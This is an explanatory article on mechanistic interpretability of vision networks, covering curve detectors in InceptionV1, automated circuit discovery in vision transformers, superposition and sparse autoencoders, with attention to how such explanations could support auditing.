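# Mechanistic interpretability of vision models: compact representations of physical dynamics and their use in auditing

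## What does it mean to explain a vision network mechanistically?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. The people who build a network design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well on example data. They end up with a network that works, but they do not know how. To explain a network for images or video, researchers look for the internal quantities that represent things such as an edge, an animal or a moving ball, and for the steps that lead from those quantities to the output.

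An auditor, who examines a system against stated requirements and need not trust its developer, could use such an account to check more than the system's test scores. This is most appealing where a network might track a moving scene with a few readable quantities, such as position and velocity. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, sets a practical standard for understanding: knowledge of the mechanisms should let a person predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

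### From a photograph to a label

Suppose that someone gives a network a photograph of a horse in a field. The photograph enters as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue brightness. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common size, comes to about 150,000 numbers. The first layer of the network combines these into new numbers, the second layer combines the results, and so on. A single neuron *j* takes the numbers *a_i* from the layer before, multiplies each by a learned weight *w_ij*, adds them up together with a constant *b_j*, and passes the sum through a simple function ρ, which in many networks turns negative values into zero:

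$$a_j = \rho\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

The result is the neuron's activation. Researchers also use the word for the list of numbers that a whole layer produces. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations differ from picture to picture. The last layer produces one score for each category, and the category with the highest score becomes the label, here "horse".

In a convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition through the 2010s, small filters slide across the picture, and each produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Early filters cover a few pixels and respond to edges or colour contrasts. Later layers combine the maps, so their filters respond to larger and more complicated patterns. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional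 layers, after training it to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The filters, which they call units, matched whole objects most often in the last convolutional layer and parts of objects most often two layers earlier.

A vision transformer starts by cutting the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and turning each patch into a list of several hundred numbers. Information then passes between patches by attention. For each patch, a component known as an attention head computes how much weight to give every patch in the picture, and adds to the patch's list a mixture of their information in those proportions. A patch that shows a horse's ear might in this way take up information from the patch that shows its muzzle. Between rounds of attention a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each patch separately. Neither the heads nor the MLPs overwrite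 the lists; they add to them, and the running total is the residual stream. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, write the step from layer ℓ to the next as

$$r^{(\ell+1)} = r^{(\ell)} + \sum_h a_h^{(\ell)} + \sum_m m^{(\ell)}$$

where *r* is the residual stream, each *a_h* is the contribution of one attention head and each *m* that of an MLP. Since the contributions simply add up, an experimenter can swap one of them for another value without touching the rest of the sum. Much of the experimental work on transformers depends on this.

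### Features, circuits, probes, interventions and world models

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations. Sometimes that direction is a single unit. For example, unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 responds to airplanes, although the network's training labels named only scenes, such as "airfield" and "hangar". To find such units, Bau and colleagues marked the image regions where a unit's activation was in its top 1%, and used a separate segmentation model to mark the regions showing each of 1,825 concepts. They divided the overlap between the two sets of regions by the area of their union, and labelled the unit with the concept that had the highest ratio. The ratio for unit 150 and airplanes was only 9.0%, but on ImageNet, a separate collection of labelled photographs, thresholding the unit's activation distinguished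 airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks store more features than they have neurons (the superposition hypothesis). Researchers then use tools such as sparse autoencoders to look for features spread across many neurons.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In a horse classifier, one might run from filters for curved outlines, through a unit for the shape of a head, to the score for "horse". Żukowska and colleagues define a circuit more exactly, as any subset of the edges in a graph of the transformer. The graph's nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and its edges are the contributions that pass between them through the residual stream. They extracted a circuit for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The circuit for one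 corgi breed shared many more edges with the circuit for another corgi breed than with the circuit for "revolver".

To find out whether a network represents a chosen variable, a researcher can train a probe, a small model that predicts the variable from the network's activations. For example, one could collect the activations for several thousand photographs of horses, label each by whether the horse faces left or right, and fit a linear model that predicts the direction from the activations. If the probe does well on new photographs, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple model can extract, but the network may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they would use probes only to generate hypotheses.

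Testing such a hypothesis requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the network's activations or connections to see how the output changes. The crudest is ablation, in which the experimenter forces a unit to output zero. In activation patching, a subtler method, the experimenter runs the network on the horse photograph and on a copy with the horse painted out, then replaces one attention head's contribution in the first run with its contribution from the second. If the score for "horse" drops sharply, that head carried something the label depended on.

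The last term, world model, is used mostly for video. It means a learned model whose internal representations support predicting how an environment changes. For example, a network might receive a clip of a ball rolling behind a box and have to predict the next frames. If its activations encode the ball's speed while the ball is hidden, and the predicted moment of reappearance depends on those activations, the network has a world model of at least this small scene. A classifier can correctly label a still picture "ball" without a world model.

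### One label, three kinds of evidence

A well-known case of classifying horse photographs shows how behavioural tests, attribution maps and mechanistic accounts differ. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older, non-neural model that summarises the statistics of small image regions. Both did very well on "horse" in the ordinary behavioural test, which measures accuracy on photographs held back from training.

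The authors then drew attribution maps, which mark the pixels that contributed most to a given output. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the output score *f*(*x*) and divides it among the *d* input pixels so that the shares *R_p* add up to the whole:

$$\sum_{p=1}^{d} R_p = f(x)$$

The large shares fell on the horse and its rider for the neural network, but on the lower left corner of the photograph for the Fisher vector classifier. That corner contained a small tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. Since the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, a classifier that recognised the tag could pass the test without recognising horses.

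A map of this kind is suggestive, so Lapuschkin and colleagues checked it by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score dropped sharply, while the neural network's output barely moved. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's label changed from "car" to "horse". These edits settled the matter without examining the inside of either model, so they were again behavioural tests. They were much better targeted, though, because the experimenters had used the map to choose what to edit.

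Their result for the neural network applies only to the network they trained. A year later, *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reported a similar experiment with a VGG-16 network on the same benchmark. Its method produces a range of maps for each photograph instead of a single map. The tag kept a high relevance even at the 5th percentile of that range, and the paper concluded that the network did rely on it. This evidence comes from maps, so it is weaker than the evidence from pasting in the tag. Still, finding that one deep network is free of the fault would not let an auditor safely assume that another is too.

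What would a mechanistic account of the "horse" label add? It would name the internal parts that respond to the tag and those that respond to the animal, trace how each feeds the "horse" score, and predict what happens when an experimenter switches either group off. With the tag parts off, for instance, the Ferrari should become a car again and untagged horses should keep their label. Bau and colleagues ran an experiment of this type on another label, "ski resort". They removed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 in turn and measured the damage. The four units that mattered most detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four together cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. With larger groups the separation became very clear:

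| Units in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| With only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

So the network depended on 20 units for nearly all of its ability to recognise ski resorts and barely needed them for the other scenes. The pattern held on average over all 365 classes. An attribution map could not have shown this, since it only marks places in a single picture. Bau and colleagues likewise wanted to know *what* a network detects, beyond the *where* that a map gives. Their account is still partial, because it does not explain how the network builds a snow detector out of edges and textures. Forcing units to zero can also put a network into states that never occur in normal use.

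Sharkey and colleagues divide the literature similarly. Attribution methods grew out of asking why a model made a particular decision, while mechanistic work grew out of asking how a model solves a general class of problems. The two overlap, because researchers also use attribution methods to work out what drives a given unit inside a network.

### What the explanation claims, and what would refute it

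Someone who offers a mechanistic explanation of "horse" claims that certain parts, connected in a certain way, produce the label, and that the rest of the network contributes little to it. The claim has consequences that an experimenter can check. Changing the named parts should change the output in the predicted direction. Keeping only those parts should preserve it, a property that goes by the name of faithfulness. For a task *T*, Żukowska and colleagues call a circuit *E_C* faithful if

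$$\mathcal{M}_T(E) - \mathcal{M}_T(E_C) \le \epsilon$$

where *E* is the full set of edges, *M_T* measures performance on the task and ε is a small tolerance. In their experiments, the edges outside the circuit carry activations from a picture with the object painted out, so that they bring no information about it. In ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, they recovered near-perfect accuracy on individual ImageNet classes with fewer than 10% of the edges.

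An explanation is most clearly refuted when intervening on the neurons it cites has no effect. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) describes a satellite image classifier in which an automatic labelling method gave 41.65% of the neurons in one layer the label "fishing". Removing all of them left the overall accuracy unchanged at 95.26%, along with the accuracy on each of the ten classes, so it would have been wrong to explain the network's decisions by a fishing concept in these neurons. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) studies a transformer that reconstructs images. Some of its neurons respond selectively to speckle, the grainy noise typical of radar images, but restoring 36 of them did not improve the reconstruction.

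If disabling part of a network changes nothing, that part may still matter, because networks can contain backup parts that take over when the main ones are disabled. When Żukowska and colleagues extracted the circuit for the same class from different samples of pictures, the results overlapped by only 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means identical sets of edges. They read this as real redundancy, with several overlapping circuits able to do the same job, and suggest treating the search's output as a distribution over plausible circuits. That seems a fair reading, but it weakens any claim about "the circuit for horses". An auditor who disabled one such circuit could not assume that the behaviour was gone. Faithfulness is also an average, and Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which a circuit matched the full network well over a whole dataset but poorly on individual examples.

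They also list harder tests. A good explanation should predict where a network will fail, and should let someone build a replacement part by hand, as one group did for the curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier. They complain that researchers in the field have too often presented hypotheses as conclusions.

### From image classifiers to language models and back

That curve-detector work dates from the field's first years, when researchers mainly studied image classifiers. *Zoom in* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) set out the programme in three claims: networks contain meaningful features, interpretable circuits connect them, and similar features and circuits appear in different models. Attention then moved to language models, where researchers developed methods for finding circuits as sets of edges, while vision researchers mostly kept studying neurons, channels and features.

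The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) held a workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision in June 2025. The announcement described the approach as "underutilized in computer vision" (CVPR, 2025). In their funding proposal, Manifund's *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, the organisers wrote that they knew of no earlier workshop on it at a computer vision conference. They attributed the small size of the field's vision community to safety, long a concern of language research and of the companies that build large language models. The follow-up in June 2026, CVPR's *How Do Vision Models Work*, widened the scope from mechanistic analysis to the scientific study of vision models in general.

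The CVF proceedings *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (2025) and *How Do Vision Models Work?* (2026) contain 11 papers each, and at least two of the 2026 papers are about attribution. None of the 22 titles mentions video or motion, although the 2025 programme included a talk on Prisma, a software toolkit that covers video. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) still describes the mechanistic study of vision transformers as "emerging".

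## How are circuits found in image models?

Researchers first found circuits by hand, mostly in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies ImageNet photographs. A small team at OpenAI spent thousands of hours studying its neurons. Chris Olah (2020) explained in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that researchers must know what two neurons respond to before they can make sense of the weight connecting them.

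### Finding out what a unit responds to

The team's main tool for this was feature visualisation. In training, an optimiser adjusts the weights to suit the pictures. In feature visualisation the weights stay fixed and the optimiser adjusts the pixels of one picture, until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[\, a_j(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

Here *a_j*(*x*) is the activation of unit *j* on the picture *x*, *R*(*x*) is a penalty that grows as the picture becomes less natural (for example, as neighbouring pixels differ more), and λ sets the penalty's weight. The optimiser usually starts from random noise. At each step it calculates whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the quantity in brackets, then shifts each pixel slightly in that direction. After many steps a pattern emerges. Without the penalty, the result is often fine-grained noise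 that activates the unit but that people can't interpret.

Olah and colleagues treat the finished visualisation as causal evidence, since everything in it is there because it made the unit fire more. But the visualisation is an extreme image, and the unit might behave differently on ordinary photographs, so they also collected dataset examples, which are photographs that activate the unit strongly, moderately or hardly at all. Dataset examples can be ambiguous when used alone. For example, unit 4b:409 in InceptionV1 (number 409 in layer 4b) fires for photographs of dogs' heads, but so would a unit that detects snouts or the texture of fur on the head. The visualisation showed a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a dog, which supports the interpretation that the unit detects dogs' heads.

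Tuning curves, which come from neuroscience, are a third tool. The experimenter varies one property of the picture, such as the angle of a line, in small steps and plots the unit's activation against it.

### Ten units for curves

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) applied these tools to ten units in layer 3b of InceptionV1. Almost everyone accepted that vision networks contain edge detectors, but many researchers doubted that deeper units had any clear meaning. Curves were a good test case because they are only slightly more complex than edges and are easy to draw artificially, and because layer 3b is close enough to the pixels that researchers can trace every connection back to the input.

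Feature visualisation produced a curve at a different orientation for each of the ten units. It still produced curves when a term was added to reward varied pictures, so the units are unlikely to respond equally to something else.

They then studied one unit, 3b:379, much more closely. It fires in only 11% of cases. The images that activate it most have curves like the one in its visualisation, and those that activate it weakly have flatter or slightly rotated curves. Straight lines tend to leave it near zero, while curves turned by more than 45 degrees push it furthest below zero. Many of the images with the highest activations show clocks, so the unit could have been a clock detector. To test this, they calculated each previous-layer activation's contribution by multiplying it by its weight into 3b:379, then visualised the contributions for each image and found that these came from the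 curved rim of the clock.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The unit's activations separated these groups well. But strong activations are very rare, and the unit usually fires weakly or not at all. When Cammarata and his colleagues weighted each activation by its size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attribute much of the rest to labelling errors, because the contribution pictures revealed faint curves in many images he had labelled as having none. They may well be right, but the contributions come from a layer that also contains curve detectors, so the check is not fully independent.

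Rotating the photographs showed that as a curve turns, one of the ten units gradually stops firing and the next begins. The plot for layer 3b in *Curve Detectors* has two large gaps in coverage, though units that respond to two orientations at once help to fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find curve features in the gaps.

The last set of tests used drawn curves, which made it possible to control radius, orientation and colour separately. Some simple drawings raised the units' activations up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Colour and fill made little difference. Sharp angles produced weaker responses than smooth arcs, and the response grew as the angles became rounder. However, barely perceptible changes in a drawing could shift an activation by several standard deviations, so although the units respond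 to curves, their activations are an unreliable way to measure them.

### Reading the weights

The weights between two units can be interpreted once we know what each unit detects. Layer 3a already contains cruder curve detectors, and Olah and colleagues examined how one of these connects to a 3b unit with the same orientation. The connection is a convolution, so it has a 5×5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. The large positive weights lie along a curve, so the 3b unit fires when the cruder detector responds to a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. For a cruder detector with the opposite orientation, the weights along the same curve are negative.

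A small invented example shows why such weights give a curve detector. Suppose that an earlier layer has three kinds of oriented-edge unit, for edges that rise from left to right, run flat, or fall. The flat-edge unit adds up the brightness just above a point and subtracts the brightness just below it, so it fires where a bright sky meets a dark roof. Say that each edge unit outputs 1 where its edge is present and 0 elsewhere. A unit for arches receives these outputs from three neighbouring positions, with the following weights:

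| Edge unit | Left position | Middle position | Right position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising edge | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Flat edge | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Falling edge | −1 | 0 | +1 |

It sums the weighted outputs, subtracts 1.5 and turns negative results into zero:

$$a = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{\theta,\,p} w_{\theta p}\, e_{\theta p} - 1.5\Big)$$

where *e_θp* is the output of the edge unit for orientation θ at position *p*. An arch rises on the left, runs flat in the middle and falls on the right, so the sum is 3 and the activation is 1.5. A sharp peak has no flat stretch, so it gives 2 and an activation of 0.5. A flat line matches only in the middle, and its sum of 1 is too small to activate the unit. A bowl gives −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, which is −2.5 after the subtraction, so the unit stays silent by a wide margin. This is roughly the ordering that the authors of *Curve Detectors* measured in 3b:379. Swapping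 the rows for rising and falling edges turns the arch unit into a bowl unit.

The real weights have the same symmetry, rotating as the orientation of the 3b unit rotates. This reduces the work of understanding the circuit, because someone who understands one curve detector nearly understands all ten. Rohin Shah, in the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, estimates the reduction at about fifty-fold. He also describes the whole chain, in which filters for simple edges feed units for rough lines, which feed units for clean lines and early curves, which feed the curve detectors.

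Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they do not understand. The 5×5 grids are also simplified, because the real connection passes through an intermediate step. They multiplied this step out, ignoring one point at which the network sets negative values to zero.

### A hand-written replacement

If the account of the weights is right, a person should be able to use it to write new ones. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits*. One author chose the weights without looking at the original network, and a short Python program filled them in. Olah's slides say the result covered hundreds of neurons across five layers, and Shah puts it at about 50,000 parameters.

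The researchers then showed the same artificial curves to both sets of detectors, over a range of radii and orientations, and the hand-written units responded approximately as the learned ones did. Such a match is unlikely to happen by accident, and it is much better evidence of understanding than a set of plausible pictures. But Shah notes that the hand-written detectors could not handle colours and textures as the originals could, so the account leaves out a part of the network that matters for real photographs. He also points out that 50,000 parameters is far fewer than the billions in a large language model.

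### The three claims of 2020

Olah and colleagues built a general programme on this example. In *Zoom in*, they compared their three claims to the three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which survived while the third was badly wrong. They called their claims speculative but said they were worth stating strongly even if some turned out to be false.

The first claim was that features are the fundamental units of a neural network. Each feature was said to correspond to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. In practice the team mostly examined single neurons. By mid-2020 Olah estimated that they understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well". Other neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. One, for example, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The team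 also found a clean car detector whose output the next layer spread across neurons that mainly detected dogs.

Their second claim was that weights connect features into circuits that people can study rigorously. A circuit for dogs' heads is a larger example than the curves. Over several layers, it keeps separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, each inhibiting the other, and then merges them into units that respond to both. Researchers can use such an account to predict the effects of editing the network. When the team removed a unit for right-facing heads with necks, for instance, the network began to misclassify animals facing right.

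The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. "Zoom In" reports curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as in InceptionV1, but describes this evidence as anecdotal. Establishing universality would require finding the same features in many networks, and then the same weights between those features. Without universality, an auditor would have to start from scratch with every new model.

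### Automating the search

The OpenAI team spent months on ten units, so later work used programs to decide which connections matter. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, scored the parts of a convolutional network by their importance to a chosen feature and removed the less important ones. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* applies the same approach to the 1,000 category outputs of AlexNet. With only 5.0% of the connections, a typical category kept 85% of its unpruned score. Andrade (2025), in a related abstract, tested the circuits on pictures not used in the pruning. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024) instead links neurons in different layers when their activations depend on one another for a given set of pictures.

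Meanwhile, researchers working on language models had settled on activation patching, which replaces activations from a clean input with those from a corrupted one. The corrupted input lacks the information of interest but is otherwise as similar as possible. Suppose the score for "zebra" is 9 on a photograph of a zebra and 2 on the corrupted version. If patching one attention head lowers the score from 9 to 5, that head carries much of the information that distinguishes the two pictures.

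Swapping a head's output changes it for every later part that receives it. One can also swap it for only one receiver, such as the MLP four layers later, which tests a single connection (an edge) instead of the whole head (a node). Edges matter because a head may serve several purposes, and an auditor can't tell from a list of important heads which connection serves which purpose. The ACDC algorithm automates the process by testing edges and deleting those with little effect. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, it recovered a circuit that people had previously found by hand.

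### Why pictures are harder to patch than sentences

Language models process text as discrete tokens, roughly words or pieces of words. To study how a model keeps track of who gave a book to whom, an experimenter can change "Anna" to "Emma" and leave every other token in place, so the two runs line up position by position.

A zebra in a photograph covers dozens of patches, and a photograph of a horse would also differ in outline, pose and background, so swapping activations between the two would mix the effects of all these differences. Covering the zebra with a grey rectangle keeps the rest of the image aligned, but the training data may not have included any pictures like this, and the score could drop for that reason alone.

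Żukowska and colleagues avoid this problem by using an existing dataset, ForAug, in which one program outlined the main object in each ImageNet photograph and another filled the outlined area with plausible background. The clean and corrupted pictures then differ only in the patches where the zebra was.

This is a drawback for auditing. Anything in the background is present in both pictures, so the edges that carry it show no difference and the search discards them. This is intentional, because the goal is to find circuits for objects. But it could hide a problem like that of the horse classifier, which relied on a small source tag in the corner of the photograph. The tag would survive the inpainting, and the search would drop the edges that carry it. The remaining circuit could still look faithful because the corrupted activations would go on supplying the tag.

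### Edge circuits in vision transformers

The method of Żukowska and colleagues, Vi-CD, adapts ACDC to vision transformers. Besides the attention heads and MLPs, their graph has a node for the input and one for the output scores. If every head also had its own incoming edges, there would be too many to test, so all the heads in a layer share one entry node. Counted this way, a ViT-B with 12 layers of 12 heads has about 2,000 edges. For a candidate circuit *E_C*, the input to node *v* is

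$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_{u} \big( i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \big)$$

where *r_u*(*x*) is what node *u* contributes on the clean picture, *r_u*(*x̃*) is what it contributes on the corrupted one, and *i_uv* is 1 if the edge from *u* to *v* belongs to the circuit and 0 if not.

The search goes through the edges one at a time, switching each to its corrupted value and measuring how much the target class's score changes over 128 photographs that the full network classifies correctly. If the change is below a threshold, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise it joins the circuit. The thresholds are chosen separately for each class, to find the smallest circuit that keeps over 80% of the original performance. The paper's main text refers to circuits for every ImageNet class, but the appendix gives thresholds for only 20.

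They tried this on a ViT-B trained to classify ImageNet images and on an OpenCLIP model. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions and classifies a picture by finding the category name that fits it best. For comparison, they ran two faster methods from research on language models, EAP and EAP-IG, which use gradients to estimate the importance of each edge instead of testing it directly.

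The near-perfect circuits in ViT-B use fewer than 10% of the edges, or at most about 200 by the count above. EAP-IG needed roughly ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy, and EAP did little better than deleting edges at random. The ranking was the same on OpenCLIP. Vi-CD is slower because it has to test each edge at least once, and it has not yet been applied to the largest models.

These accuracies were measured only on pictures of the target class, so a circuit that pushed every picture towards "zebra" would also score very well. There is some evidence against this, because merging the circuits for two classes produced a circuit that could tell the two apart without further training, which should not happen if both circuits were indiscriminate. I would still be more comfortable with a test of each zebra circuit on pictures of horses.

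A further experiment tests whether the circuits are useful for changing a model. CLIP models are vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word on a picture and the model gives that word as the label. To find the edges responsible, Żukowska and colleagues reversed the usual roles. The picture with the word served as the clean input and the same picture without it as the corrupted one, so the circuit consisted of the edges that carry the text. For each part of the circuit they averaged the difference between the two sets of activations to get a direction *v*, and then removed the component along it:

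$$h' = h - \alpha\, \max(0, c)\, v$$

where *h* is the activation for one patch, *c* is how far it extends along *v*, and α is the strength of the change. They averaged the results over 13 words that worked well as attacks:

| Where the text appears | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy with text, before and after | Accuracy without text, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
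| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Around the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The fall in attack success is partly built in, because the results are reported at the strength where it had dropped by about 90%, so the accuracies are more informative. The defence lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs by little more than one percentage point when it targets text inside the picture, but by seven when it targets text around the border. Applying the same change to random edges suppressed the attack much less, so the effect depended on which edges the search had selected. The contrast was weaker in a second test, where a model had to avoid matching harmless pictures with captions that mentioned weapons. The error rate fell from 11.68% to about 5% with the weapon circuits and to about 9% with random edges, so disturbing almost any set of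 edges would have produced some of the improvement.

### What the circuits cover

Nearly all of this work concerns how a single image looks. The circuits respond to curves, dogs' heads, object categories and printed words, and none of them has to relate one frame to the next. Żukowska and colleagues note that even for still images, tasks other than classification remain largely unexplored.

The orientation of a curve is the closest thing to a physical variable here. The ten units in layer 3b represent it jointly, so reading the angle means comparing several activations. Position and speed in a video might be represented similarly, but finding their circuits by patching would take different inputs. Inpainting can remove a ball from a scene, whereas isolating speed requires two clips that differ only in how fast the ball moves.

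## Are single neurons readable, or must activations be decomposed first?

The hand-traced curve circuits and the automated edge searches both treat the network's own neurons, heads and MLPs as the parts of an explanation. An auditor can read such an explanation only if a person can describe what each part does. Polysemantic neurons put this in doubt. Most researchers came to explain them by superposition, in which features share neurons because their directions overlap. They therefore trained a second network to separate the features before studying them. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped propose this explanation for vision networks, said it had been a mistake.

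### Cats, cars and dogs in InceptionV1

Two of the OpenAI team's findings did much to persuade the field that single neurons are not always readable. The team found a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and a circuit in which a neuron that detects only cars feeds into a set of dog neurons. The circuit was more puzzling because one would expect the next layer to build a better car detector.

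Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues concluded in 2020 that the network was storing the car as a pattern across the dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Few photographs have both a car and a dog as their subject, so the two uses would seldom interfere with each other. If this is right, the label "dog detector" leaves out an important part of what such a neuron does. An auditor who switched one off to see how the network handles dogs would also damage its handling of cars.

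### Five features in two neurons

A small example shows how several features can share a few neurons. Suppose that a layer has only two neurons, whose activations may be negative, and that the network needs to keep track of five objects. It gives each object a direction in the plane, with 72 degrees between neighbours:

| Object | Direction | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
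| Dog | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Boat | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Clock | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Flower | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Someone who studied neuron 1 alone would find that it fires strongly for cars and weakly for dogs and flowers, and would call it polysemantic. A later layer can still recover the objects. For each object, it measures how far the two activations extend along that object's direction, subtracts 0.31, and sets negative results to zero. When a picture contains two objects, their activations add up:

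| Picture contains | Activations | What the later layer recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Car | (1.00, 0.00) | Car 0.69 |
| Car and dog | (1.31, 0.95) | Car 1.00, dog 1.00 |
| Car and boat | (0.19, 0.59) | Dog 0.31 |

The later layer reads the first two pictures correctly. In the third, the car and boat signals largely cancel, and the layer detects a dog that isn't there. The same kind of error occurs with any two objects that are not neighbours on the circle, which makes five bad pairs. If each object independently appears in one photograph in a hundred, a bad pair appears in about one photograph in 2,000, so the network can represent five features in two dimensions and seldom be wrong. The scheme would be useless if each object appeared in half of all photographs.

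Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They generated lists *x* of *n* artificial features. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network had to compress the list into *m* numbers, fewer than *n*, and then restore it:

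$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\ W^{\top}h + b)$$

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Here *I_i* is the importance of feature *i*, and column *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction the network assigns to it. One experiment used 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before.

When the features were dense, meaning rarely zero, the network kept the five most important ones at right angles and dropped the other 15. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five. The less important features were the first to share an axis, in opposite pairs with positive values representing one feature and negative values the other, and more complicated arrangements followed. A version of the network that did not set negative values to zero never stored more than five, because it could not filter out the small false readings that overlap creates.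 The same group also got a network to compute the absolute values of features stored this way, which shows that networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them.

The experimenters made the features themselves, so they knew exactly what the network should contain and that superposition described it correctly. They said they did not know how far the result extends to real networks. The basic experiment is also limited because its features are independent of one another, so none resembles any other. A network trained on photographs, without the capacity to represent every feature separately, could merge saloon cars and estate cars into one "car" feature, but this network had no similar features to merge.

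### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

If a layer is in superposition, the natural remedy is to look for the directions instead of the neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector *x* as a sum of entries from a learned dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each *d_i* is a direction, and *f_i*(*x*), which is never negative, is the amount of it present. The dictionary has more entries than the layer has neurons, but only a few should be active for any one input. Training minimises

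$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, whose strength λ the researcher chooses. The penalty includes the length of *d_i* because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce it without becoming sparser, by making the amounts tiny and the directions long.

The five objects above show why the penalty helps. Two possible dictionaries both reconstruct every single-object picture perfectly. The first has four entries, for the positive and negative directions of each neuron. It needs 0.81 of one entry and 0.59 of another for the boat, a total of 1.40, and its average total over the five objects is 1.26. The second has one entry per object, and its total is always 1. The penalty therefore favours the second, which is the one a person would want. But it does not undo the collisions.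 For the picture of a car and a boat, the exact description with the smallest total is 0.62 of "dog".

### What the dictionaries found in vision

Liv Gorton applied the method to the first five layers of InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024). She took activations from 10 positions in each ImageNet training photograph, favouring positions with large activations because most of the others show only background. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many entries as there were neurons, and each was trained on 5 billion activations.

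The dictionaries contained the missing curve detectors, which Gorton checked with the OpenAI team's drawn curves, and also entries that separated the mixed responses of single neurons. For example, one neuron in layer 3b responds to boundaries with fur on one side, and its activity split into a general boundary detector and a fur detector. A neuron in an earlier layer, which the OpenAI team could not categorise, split into detectors for brightness gradients, colour contrast and fine stripes.

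Gorton's most striking case was a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three entries, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more with stronger sparsity penalties. The double-curve entry grew weaker and the single-curve entries grew stronger. This fits her suspicion, but it also means the answer depends on the penalty strength λ, which the researcher chooses. If InceptionV1 uses the two curves together somewhere, a strong enough penalty might hide it.

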